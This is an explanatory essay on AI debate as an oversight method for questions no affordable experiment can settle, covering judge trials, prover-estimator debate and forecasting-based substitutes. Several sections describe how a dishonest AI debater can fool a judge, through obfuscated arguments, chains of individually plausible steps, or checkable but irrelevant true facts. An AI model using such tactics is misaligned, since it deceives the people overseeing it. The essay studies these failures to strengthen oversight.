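A developer can estimate how often an experiment could settle a debate by checking a sample of questions. Two hundred, drawn at random from those that people intend to put to the system, would give the share to within about seven percentage points. For each question, several people who know the subject would propose the best test they could think of, estimate its cost, duration and likely strength, and say whether anyone would permit it. They would sometimes disagree, and sometimes miss a test that a cleverer person would have found, so the result would be a lower bound. It would still be much better than a percentage borrowed from cardiology,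 and the exercise would cost far less than most of the proposed experiments.

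## What a debate has left when no experiment can be run

Suppose a developer checks such a sample and finds that a third of the questions have no affordable test. People may still put those questions to the system, the debaters will still argue, and the judge will still have to name a winner. A pessimist could argue that the verdict will be worthless:

1. A debate tracks the truth only if it ends in something the judge can check.
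2. Some disputes end in claims that only an experiment could check.
3. Nobody can afford the experiment.
4. So the judge's verdict in those disputes rests on what the judge believed beforehand.

The claims about experiments are true of many disputes, though fewer than it may seem. Some debates can be settled without an experiment, as archival evidence settled whether tactical warheads were in Cuba. Whether a test is affordable also depends on the date, the purpose and the designs people have thought of. Still, no experiment can show what Soviet officers would have done under attack in October 1962. The argument's assumptions about checking and its conclusion about prior beliefs are weaker than these claims.

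### Judges who can check nothing

In the game with the hidden photograph, the threat of a revealed pixel deters the players from lying. An experiment that no one can afford to run doesn't deter them. If a debater puts the risk of a reactor catastrophe at one in ten million a year, the opponent can't check that figure by running a thousand reactors for 30,000 years.

Argument alone can move people towards the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a trial in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Before reading a debate, 41.3% of judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Among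 judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a smaller gain on 121 claims about COVID-19, where debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most harm when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49.3% of whom kept it.

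So it is too strong to say that debate leads judges to the truth only when they can check something. But both trials used questions with known answers, as debate trials generally do, because nobody can count correct verdicts without knowing which verdicts are correct. The researchers chose the COVID-19 claims partly because reliable sources could verify them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* mentions earlier work on subjective questions, but those have no correct answer. We therefore can't learn from these trials how often debate gets the right answer to a factual question that nobody can settle.

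This is a serious gap, because a strong model has probably read about supersonic aircraft and can give the judge real information about them. But in a dispute over how much a bond-buying programme raised output, neither debater has read the true figure anywhere.

Prior beliefs mattered considerably even in these trials. Among people who started out wrong about a COVID-19 claim, 61.5% of those with low confidence corrected themselves after a debate, but only 33.3% of those with high confidence did. Some AI judges were harder to correct. When the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 included a true general belief about the topic, it picked the true statement 91.4% of the time before the debates and 93.4% afterwards. When they included a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the same debates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

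A model instructed to hold a belief may just be following that instruction, so these figures probably exaggerate how much an ordinary AI judge would resist changing its view. On the other hand, the debaters in these trials could draw on published facts, and prior beliefs should matter more when fewer facts are available.

Irving and colleagues worried about this in 2018 and suggested, among other remedies, a majority vote of several judges. Voting seems to help. When the human judges in the newer trial voted in groups, with votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Voting removes mistakes that judges make independently, but not beliefs they all share, and people from one country or profession may share many beliefs about deterrence or public spending.

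### Winning by admitting ignorance

The pessimist also assumes that the judge has to accept one debater's answer. Irving and colleagues would instead have the judge reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the argument, an agent could win any debate by saying that nobody knows. In their vacation example, Alice might claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat her by finding an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no advantage of Alaska offsets.

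They illustrate the rule with a game that may be too long for the debate. Suppose the question is who will win, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to find out. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be answered within the limit. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the answer depends on later moves.

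Alice has to show that very long games affect the answer, not just that they exist. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last over $10^{47}$.

Irving and colleagues show the difference with two small trees of moves. One player wants a high score and the other wants a low one, and they disagree about whether the score will be 4 or less under best play. The debate stops after two moves, though some lines of play take three. In one tree, the player who wants a low score can always reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so a plea of ignorance fails. In the other tree, the player who wants a high score chooses a three-move line, which the other player can avoid only by accepting a score of 10. The true value is 5, but the debate stops too soon to show this, so the plea succeeds.

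Factual disputes are limited by the cost of evidence, rather than by the number of moves as games are. If a debater claims that no affordable test can settle the dispute, Bob can refute this by naming one. The comparison with games isn't exact, because Bob may fail to think of a test that exists.

The rule must also avoid rewarding claims of ignorance too much or too little. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that we can never know anything for certain. A developer would notice this failure, because nearly every debate would end in a plea of ignorance. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because a debate looks like a success when Alice gives a confident answer instead of admitting ignorance, as she should have, and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

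How often agents admit ignorance depends on how the debate is scored. Suppose a winning answer earns 1 point, a losing answer loses 1 point, and a justified admission of ignorance earns 0.4. An agent whose answer has a probability $p$ of winning expects $2p-1$ points from giving it, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 70%. If the judge can check the answer, $p$ is roughly the probability that the answer is right; otherwise, it is the probability that the judge will believe it. If the judge already thinks that bond purchases work, an agent might be 90% sure of winning by saying so, however little it knows. The reward for admitting ignorance therefore works worst on questions the judge can't check, where it is most needed, unless the opponent can convince the judge that the confident answer has no support.

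Judges can also admit ignorance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* pooled human judgments to examine this, and 61.3% of them were correct after the debates. Accuracy was 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. The judges in the COVID-19 trial were also too confident, especially when they rated their confidence above 80. A judge's doubts are therefore worth recording, but a judge's confidence doesn't show that the question has been settled.

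Another warning sign is a judge who keeps changing sides. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. If each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, the debate hasn't converged, and a verdict would depend on who spoke last.

People can also know a lot about a question they can't settle. Someone who can't say whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or 1% may still be sure that it isn't 20%. A judge who could only choose between a definite answer and "nobody knows" would lose that information.

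### Arguing over probabilities

The 2018 proposal let debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a complete protocol. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn.

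The protocol is useful against obfuscated arguments because Bob never has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can find the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten claims is false. Under the older rules, Bob had to identify the false one, which he couldn't do. Now he gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his error in the next round is at most one point.

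When Bob's probability for a claim doesn't match what his probabilities for its subclaims imply, Alice earns points if she named the right direction of the error and loses points if she named the wrong one. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with human judgment.

In the earlier dispute over whether an American invasion of Cuba would have led to a nuclear exchange, Alice says that it would, and Bob puts the chance at 2%. Alice splits her claim into two parts, that Soviet officers would have fired their tactical weapons and that the United States would then have replied with its own. Bob gives 10% for the first and accepts McNamara's 99% for the second. Together these imply 9.9%, so Alice says that 2% was too low and earns points for the difference. The judge can see that Bob contradicted himself without running an experiment.

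Alice then says that 10% is too low for the chance that the Soviet officers would have fired, which she puts at 50%. Alice and Bob could divide this claim further, into what the officers had heard from Moscow and how they would have behaved if they lost contact. At some point the protocol needs an answer from outside the debate, and no one can supply it. A judge could give an opinion, but would side with Bob if they trusted Moscow's ban on firing and with Alice if they didn't.

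Until the last round, the points measure only whether Bob's figures are consistent with each other. He could put the chance that the officers would have fired at 10% and the whole claim at 9.9%, or at 50% and 49.5%, and be consistent either way. The proof that an honest prover can win depends on the final human judgment. Because the possible reward grows every round, a prover who loses points early can win them back when Bob, or finally the human, has to tell the truth. If the human doesn't know the truth, the guarantee no longer covers the question people care about.

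The guarantee has another condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of having the wrong answer. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the main conclusion then has at most a probability

$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

of changing, however the errors are arranged. In their example, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all studies, would remove the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being reversed, but the majority is certain to disappear. So $\rho$ is 4.

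An argument that needs ten separate claims to be true is less stable. If exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, every claim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. Here $\rho$ is 10. A fault tree that depends on a long list of safety claims has this problem. If a conclusion depends on a single experiment, it is no more likely to be wrong than the experiment's result, so $\rho$ is 1. Such a dispute is therefore stable, but it still lacks the answer for the last round.

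Instability also reduces the reward for honesty. The honest prover's average score is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the argument divides and the last round is worth up to 1 point. With three divisions, this minimum is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. A true argument that isn't stable enough may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind, and they would rather reject both. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof.

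Arguing over probabilities still gives the judge a better answer than a bare verdict. In the Cuban example, the judge can report that the chance of a nuclear exchange was probably between 10% and 50%. That would have been far more useful to a president deciding whether to invade than knowing who debated better. But the range comes from what the debaters and the judge already believed, not from a measurement.

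### Records and consistent stories

A debate can expose false statements about the record even when the main claim is untestable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from software, in which one AI system writes a long program and another criticises it. After several exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a software library the company is using, which a person can look up in seconds. Similarly, debaters who disagree about the invasion of Cuba can require each other to produce the order of October 27 or the inventory of warheads. A debater whose argument depends on the Soviet garrison being unarmed will lose, but several other accounts will survive because the record is compatible with all of them.

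Checks for consistency can also help. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the lying agent had to name its false digit at the start. Irving and colleagues also tried a version without this commitment, in which the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest agent's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Commitment therefore made a large difference without giving the judge more pixels, but it worked because the judge could check the liar's claim against the real pixels it did see.

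Prover-estimator debate uses a related check in its last round. It puts the final question to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so the copy can't adjust its answer to suit what Alice has already argued. But Alice and the copy learned from the same data. If that data contained a mistake, both may repeat it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Weinberg thought cross-examination had a similar limit. He thought it was useful for establishing a witness's credibility, meaning whether the witness is telling the whole truth as he sees it, but that lawyers couldn't use it to establish competence, which he defined as the ability to recognise scientific truth. Skilled questioning might have shown that General Gribkov was sincere about Cuba, for example, but it would hardly have corrected his count of the warheads.

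Consistency is an especially weak test for stories about what might have happened. Irving and colleagues describe how, in simulations that include chance, a dishonest debater can choose the outcome of each chance event so that every step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. If Alice's path from an invasion to a peaceful settlement has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, a judge who examines one step at a time may never notice that the whole path has only about an 11% chance.

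Bob can show that Alice's story doesn't settle the question by responding with an equally plausible story that ends in nuclear war. But a dishonest Bob could respond the same way even if Alice's story really was typical. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

### When a little checking does harm

An informal experiment in 2026 suggests that a judge who can check a few facts does not necessarily do better than one who can check none. A researcher had a language model write detailed descriptions of three fictional worlds, along with 106 questions about them. Answering each question required combining and weighing several facts. For example, did a blockade strengthen or weaken one state's economy relative to its rival's? Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

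Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized language model, read the description and argued for opposite answers. The judge, which had not read it, was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It could ask a limited number of factual questions, which another copy of the larger model answered from the description with "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

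| Factual questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most of these figures come from 318 debates, three for each question, but the trial with 20 questions covered only 39 debates. None of those 39 was a dishonest win, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 8%, so the trial doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none. The rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is much too large to be chance. The smaller judge's rise is less certain, because the three debates on each question are not fully independent.

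One explanation is that the source, a model that answered the judge's questions, made mistakes. In one case, the judge asked whether the description said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that the party had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The source should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. Such errors explain about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge was right without any questions and wrong with some. If a better source had prevented them, the dishonest debater might have won about 5% of the debates with two questions instead of 9.4%, but that would still be more than 1.9%.

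Faulty answers explain far fewer of the smaller judge's new mistakes. In about 80% of them, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the main question. A stronger judge should do this less often, though people also tend to trust someone whose facts check out.

Both kinds of mistake could easily occur with nominated experiments. A trial that is too small often finds no clear effect, which amounts to "not addressed". A judge who reads that result as "no" would wrongly rule against whoever predicted an effect. A dishonest debater could also nominate a cheap experiment whose result is sure to favor it but has little to do with the dispute. If the judge can't afford the decisive experiment, they may be tempted to run the cheap one instead and give the debater unearned credit.

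The larger judge may have succeeded with no questions partly because the dishonest debater lied in a fairly weak way. In a sample exchange about the blockade, it largely accepted its opponent's figures for iron production and lost tolls, and argued only about what they meant. A stronger or better-trained debater might invent its own figures, and a judge with no way to check would have more trouble choosing between the two sets.

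### One model and many answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026) describes an alternative in which a single model proves its conclusion to a judge who looks up only a few of the facts behind it. This would remove the need to assume that two debaters are equally able and that one is truthful. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no such method covers every computation that relies on outside answers. Roughly, if changing any single answer would change the conclusion, the judge would have to check them all.

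*How to Avoid Debate* therefore considers robust conclusions, which stay the same if a small share of the answers they rest on are wrong. Suppose a model bases a conclusion on 100,000 answers from human experts. It first commits to the full list with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't change any entry later. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the list. Finally, the judge picks entries at random and asks the experts whether those entries are correct.

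If the conclusion holds even when 1% of the 100,000 answers are wrong, a dishonest model has to falsify more than 1,000 of them to change it. A judge who checks 300 answers at random, instead of all 100,000, would miss every false one only about 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

A conclusion that depends on one experiment has no such protection. The model needs to falsify only one entry in the list, and 300 random checks would find it 0.3% of the time. Debate works much better because an opponent can point directly to the false entry. But if that entry is the result of an experiment nobody can run, the judge can't verify it with either method.

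*How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes a conclusion more robust to mistakes in human judgment, but a government can't rerun a recession to get a majority answer about a stimulus. It can collect many studies of the recession, as Fabo and colleagues did for quantitative easing, and a few bad studies wouldn't change the conclusion that most of them find a positive effect. But that claim is only about what the studies found. If most of them misjudge what would have happened without the policy, the claim about the economy is wrong no matter how many studies agree.

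A second version of the method still requires a real outside answer, but only one. It assumes that all the possible answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a single random point will almost always tell them apart. The same idea works for more complicated curves, and a database can be converted into this form. But nobody has found a pattern of this kind linking one country's response to a tax cut with the outcomes of past experiments.

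### What Weinberg wanted from adversaries

Weinberg reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about when adversaries are useful. He wrote in 1972 that questions science can answer should go through its normal procedures, such as experiments and criticism by other experts. For questions that no reasonably quick and cheap research could answer, he thought the best alternative was adversary procedures, meaning formal hearings in which people with opposing views argue before someone who has the power to decide.

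His main example was the licensing of nuclear reactors in the United States. Opponents of a reactor could appear before a licensing board and cross-examine the applicant's experts. Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every question they could first and leave only the rest for argument. Everyone agreed, for example, that without further protection, a certain type of reactor would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and he thought the public should help to debate questions of that kind.

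His view is compatible with the pessimist's, because a licensing board has a different task from the judge in an AI debate. The board has to decide whether to allow the reactor, which it can do without knowing the true probability of an accident. It may grant a licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe, so doubt can be enough for it to refuse. That may be a reasonable decision, but it doesn't show that the reactor is dangerous. If a developer used the refusal to train an AI system, the system would learn to treat "the reactor is unsafe" as the correct answer even though the board hadn't established it.

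Weinberg also valued hearings because they can force experts to say where their knowledge ends. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were in a bitter dispute with most nuclear scientists over low doses of radiation, and neither side would quite admit that the question was unresolvable. A debate that rewards justified ignorance could serve the same purpose as a hearing. Even if it didn't settle the dispute, it could give the judge a list of agreed facts, a list of contradictions, and a short statement of what remains unknown.

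Argument can mislead, however. Weinberg noticed that an unlikely accident seemed more plausible once people had discussed it in public, and that American reactors had acquired one safety system after another as a result. He thought this was an improvement and noted that Soviet engineers, who faced much less public debate, had until recently built some reactors without containment shells. But a judge who wants an accurate probability should be wary of the same effect. A debater who describes a disaster in detail may raise the judge's estimate without giving evidence that the disaster is likely.

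Others wanted to use adversarial argument for questions of fact. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Scientists on opposing sides would argue before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule on the facts and leave questions of value to elected officials. Using scientists as judges partly answers Weinberg's objection that lawyers can't judge scientific competence. The procedure also resembles AI debate, since the panel would hear arguments only about statements that one side made and the other disputed.

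In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended trying a science court, but the United States never set up a permanent one. The best-known attempt was in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to settle the dispute, but the farmers and the power companies never agreed on its terms, and it never met.

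## Substitutes for a decisive experiment

The power companies in Minnesota built their line without a ruling from the science court. Governments also often have to act before anyone has settled the facts. They can still look for weaker evidence than a decisive experiment would provide, such as surrogate outcomes. They can also test a small part of a policy, consult forecasters, or use AI to make research cheaper. If none of this settles the dispute, there may still be a choice both sides can accept.

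### Testing one link in a chain

According to the broken windows theory, which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling put forward in 1982, visible disorder such as smashed windows and graffiti leads to serious crime. Many cities cited the theory when they cracked down on minor offences. To test a crackdown directly, researchers would have to persuade police forces to crack down only in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. *Mechanism Experiments and Policy Evaluations* (Ludwig, Kling and Mullainathan, 2011) suggests a much cheaper test, in which researchers buy used cars, break the windows of half of them, park them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, and see whether serious crime goes up.

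This is called a mechanism experiment because it tests one link in a causal chain instead of the whole policy. The chain here is that a crackdown reduces disorder, and less disorder means less serious crime. If the crackdown removes a share $a$ of the disorder, and removing all of it would cut burglary by $b$, then the crackdown cuts burglary by roughly $a \times b$ through this chain.

Suppose Alice claims that a crackdown will cut burglary by 20% in this way. If the experiment shows that $b$ is at most 5%, she is wrong, because even removing all the disorder would not cut burglary by that much. If $b$ is 30%, her claim could be true, but the experiment has not established it. The police might remove only a tenth of the disorder, which would cut burglary by 3%. They might also anger residents so much that people stop reporting crimes.

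If a test shows that one link in the causal chain fails, it refutes only the claim that the policy works through that link. Police who stop people for dodging fares sometimes find illegal guns, so a crackdown could reduce crime even if broken windows had no effect on it. A few damaged cars may also be too small a dose to reproduce the effect of years of neglect. Alice and Bob would need to agree on the chain and the dose before the test, or Alice could use either point to dismiss a negative result.

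Researchers have confirmed one version of the link between disorder and crime. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) left an envelope that visibly contained five euros sticking out of a Dutch mailbox. The envelope was stolen by 13% of passers-by when the mailbox was clean and by 27% when it was covered in graffiti. Yet Scholars Strategy Network's *How Broken Windows Do—and Do Not—Matter* reports that systematic reviews found little support for broken windows theory or for zero-tolerance policing. The two findings are compatible, since someone who would steal five euros may not be willing to commit a burglary.

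The dispute over quantitative easing has a similar structure. On March 18, 2009, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy up to $300 billion of long-term government bonds, and the yield on ten-year bonds fell by about half a percentage point that day. Few economists doubt that the announcement caused the fall. The dispute is about later effects, such as how much more companies invest when long-term rates are lower.

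In an AI debate, a mechanism experiment is more useful to Bob, who denies that a policy works, than to Alice, who says it does. Bob needs to show only that one step in the causal chain fails, while Alice needs every step to work and the side effects to be small.

### Paying people to predict each other

Tournament organisers normally pay forecasters for accuracy, which they can't do if the answer never becomes known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. The organisers pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that group is to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point,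 an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

An answer that takes little effort can also be a Schelling point. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if all three answers match. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and the prize is worth the effort, they have to do it too. The method therefore depends on whom the organisers recruit.

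Karger and colleagues designed it partly for questions about the effects of policies, where ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose a forecaster estimates deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so someone who believes masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without. The organisers avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the government introduced the mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same.

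In June 2021, researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on actual accuracy, another competed for prizes based on reciprocal scoring, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people said they were, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by actual accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

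This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the people in the reciprocal group knew they had to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They could also start from published figures, since today's oil price is a good guide to the price in three weeks. The result is weaker evidence about questions without such figures.

The second study came closer to that kind of question. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how each of 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50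 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' ranking of stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, although governments often issued milder orders than the one in the study.

Nobody knows the correct ranking, but the total number of deaths became known. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000, which was close to their 75th percentile and so not a terrible miss. But if the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who wrote the true figure would have earned less than one who wrote 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

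### Answers that are more common than expected

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards honesty when only the respondent knows the true answer, as with opinions or private behaviour. Everyone answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if more people give it than the group predicted. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of how common it is, so they usually expect others to underestimate how many people share it.

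*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the names and terms were made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

The same idea can sometimes find a correct answer that most people get wrong. Many Americans think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that this mistake is common. Suppose 60% of respondents say that it is Philadelphia, 40% say that it isn't, and everyone predicted a split of 80 to 20. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so the two answers earn

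$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} \approx -0.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.69.$$

The method correctly picks the minority's answer, but it works because some respondents know the right answer and know why the others are wrong. Nobody knows the effect of a bond-buying programme the way people know the capital of Pennsylvania, so a surprisingly common answer to that question may only show that one school of economists has more members than the rest expected.

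### Markets that never learn the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade on what will happen and get their money when it does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that pays without learning what happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then pays each forecaster, apart from the last few, for improving on the forecast before theirs, using the final forecast in place of the truth. If the previous forecast was $q_0$, Alice's is $q$ and the final one is $r$, her payment is proportional to

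$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose each unit is worth $100, the previous forecast was 50%, and Alice raises it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she earns $16.70. If it is 30%, she loses $25.66. An ordinary market of this kind would use the same formula with $r$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. She would gain $33.65 if it happened and lose $51.08 if it didn't.

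Alice might try to mislead later forecasters, because they see her forecast and the formula pays more when the final forecast is close to certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough people, each with new information, forecast after her. Their evidence should then outweigh hers, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The last few forecasters have too few people after them, so they receive a flat fee. If the organisers closed the market with a probability of 1 in 25 after each forecast, an average of 20 forecasters would be paid by the formula and 5 would receive the fee. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody on the formula earns anything, which removes one reason to copy.

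Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, have the same prior beliefs, and have information that is independent given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the wider family of such schemes and finds encouraging but limited evidence. In one experiment, people guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to get a clue. Those whose pay depended on other people's answers did more of this work than those with no incentive, but less than those whose pay depended on the right answer. In a separate study, a related scheme had no effect on honesty. The review also argues that a simpler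 market, which pays traders the closing price, is a bubble because nothing outside it determines what the price should be.

In one case, the organisers of an ordinary market had to pay traders according to its final prices. Psychologists had traded on whether published studies would replicate, but the replications took much longer than planned. The final prices correctly predicted 75% of the results. However, the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay, so the case provides little evidence of how people behave when they know that no result will come.

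### When informed people share a mistake

All of these schemes can pay people for agreeing on a falsehood. To see why, suppose that each economist's estimate of a policy's effect is

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect, $b$ is an error that they all share, perhaps from a method they all learned, and $e_i$ is a separate error for each person. The difference between two economists' estimates contains neither $\theta$ nor $b$, so a scheme that pays them for agreeing can't detect the shared error.

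Suppose a programme raised output by 0.5%, but most economists say 1.5% because the usual method overstates the effect by one percentage point. A tournament pays each participant $100 minus $100 times the squared distance, in percentage points, between their answer and the other group's median, which is 1.5%. Alice has discovered the flaw in the method and believes the true figure is 0.5%. If she reports that, she gets nothing. If she reports 1.5%, she gets $100, even though she knows it is wrong.

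The self-resolving market rests on the assumption that participants have independent information, so it does not cover economists who share a method. The assumption is reasonable for a dozen people who each saw part of an event, but much less so for a dozen who read the same 54 studies, and it hardly applies to copies of one AI model.

Karger and colleagues' partial remedy is to let people share what they know before they forecast. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. Alice can then expect the other team to know about the flaw and can safely use it in her forecast. A debate could also bring the flaw into the open before anyone is scored. Neither method helps if nobody has discovered the flaw.

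### Trusting people who have been right before

A judge who can't check a claim may still be able to check who tends to be right. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions. The winning team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was 35% to 72% more accurate than four rival teams. Some of its members, the original superforecasters, kept doing well year after year.

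It doesn't take many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones, but the questions have to resolve first. Suppose Alice gives each of a series of events an 80% chance, Bob gives each 60%, and Alice's probabilities are correct. By the sample-size rule, about 33 independent events would favour her by 20 to 1 on average. She could have that record in a month if the events all resolve within a month, but she would have to wait thirty years if they take that long.

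People want to use forecasters' records on short-range questions to decide whom to trust on long-range ones, but skill may not carry over. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on border changes, where specialists had no short-range advantage. So skill seems to last on some subjects, and a short-range advantage hints at which ones. However, the study compared specialists with generalists, and didn't compare people who had good records with people who had bad ones.

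Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are also cautious in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, arguing that better forecasting would be very valuable even if the gains were modest and covered only the next one to five years. On AI risk, a judge could not use forecasters' short-range records to choose a side, because short-range accuracy in the 2022 existential risk tournament had almost no correlation with what people believed about 2100.

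Another scheme, *choice-matching*, tries to tie an unanswerable question to an answerable one. Each person answers both, and their pay depends partly on how well the people who gave the same answer to the unanswerable question did on the answerable one. As an example, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* pairs the question of how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 with whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Someone who doubts fusion should want to be grouped with other doubters, since she expects them to make better forecasts about the milestone.

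The scheme needs people to agree that the two answers go together. Researchers in Warsaw tried it by pairing a question about how much residents would pay for solar panels with one about how much of a sum of money they would give to reforestation. Only 54% of people in a survey thought that someone willing to pay more for one would also pay more for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. The AI-risk project had a similar problem with its cruxes, because people disagreed about what the early evidence would mean.

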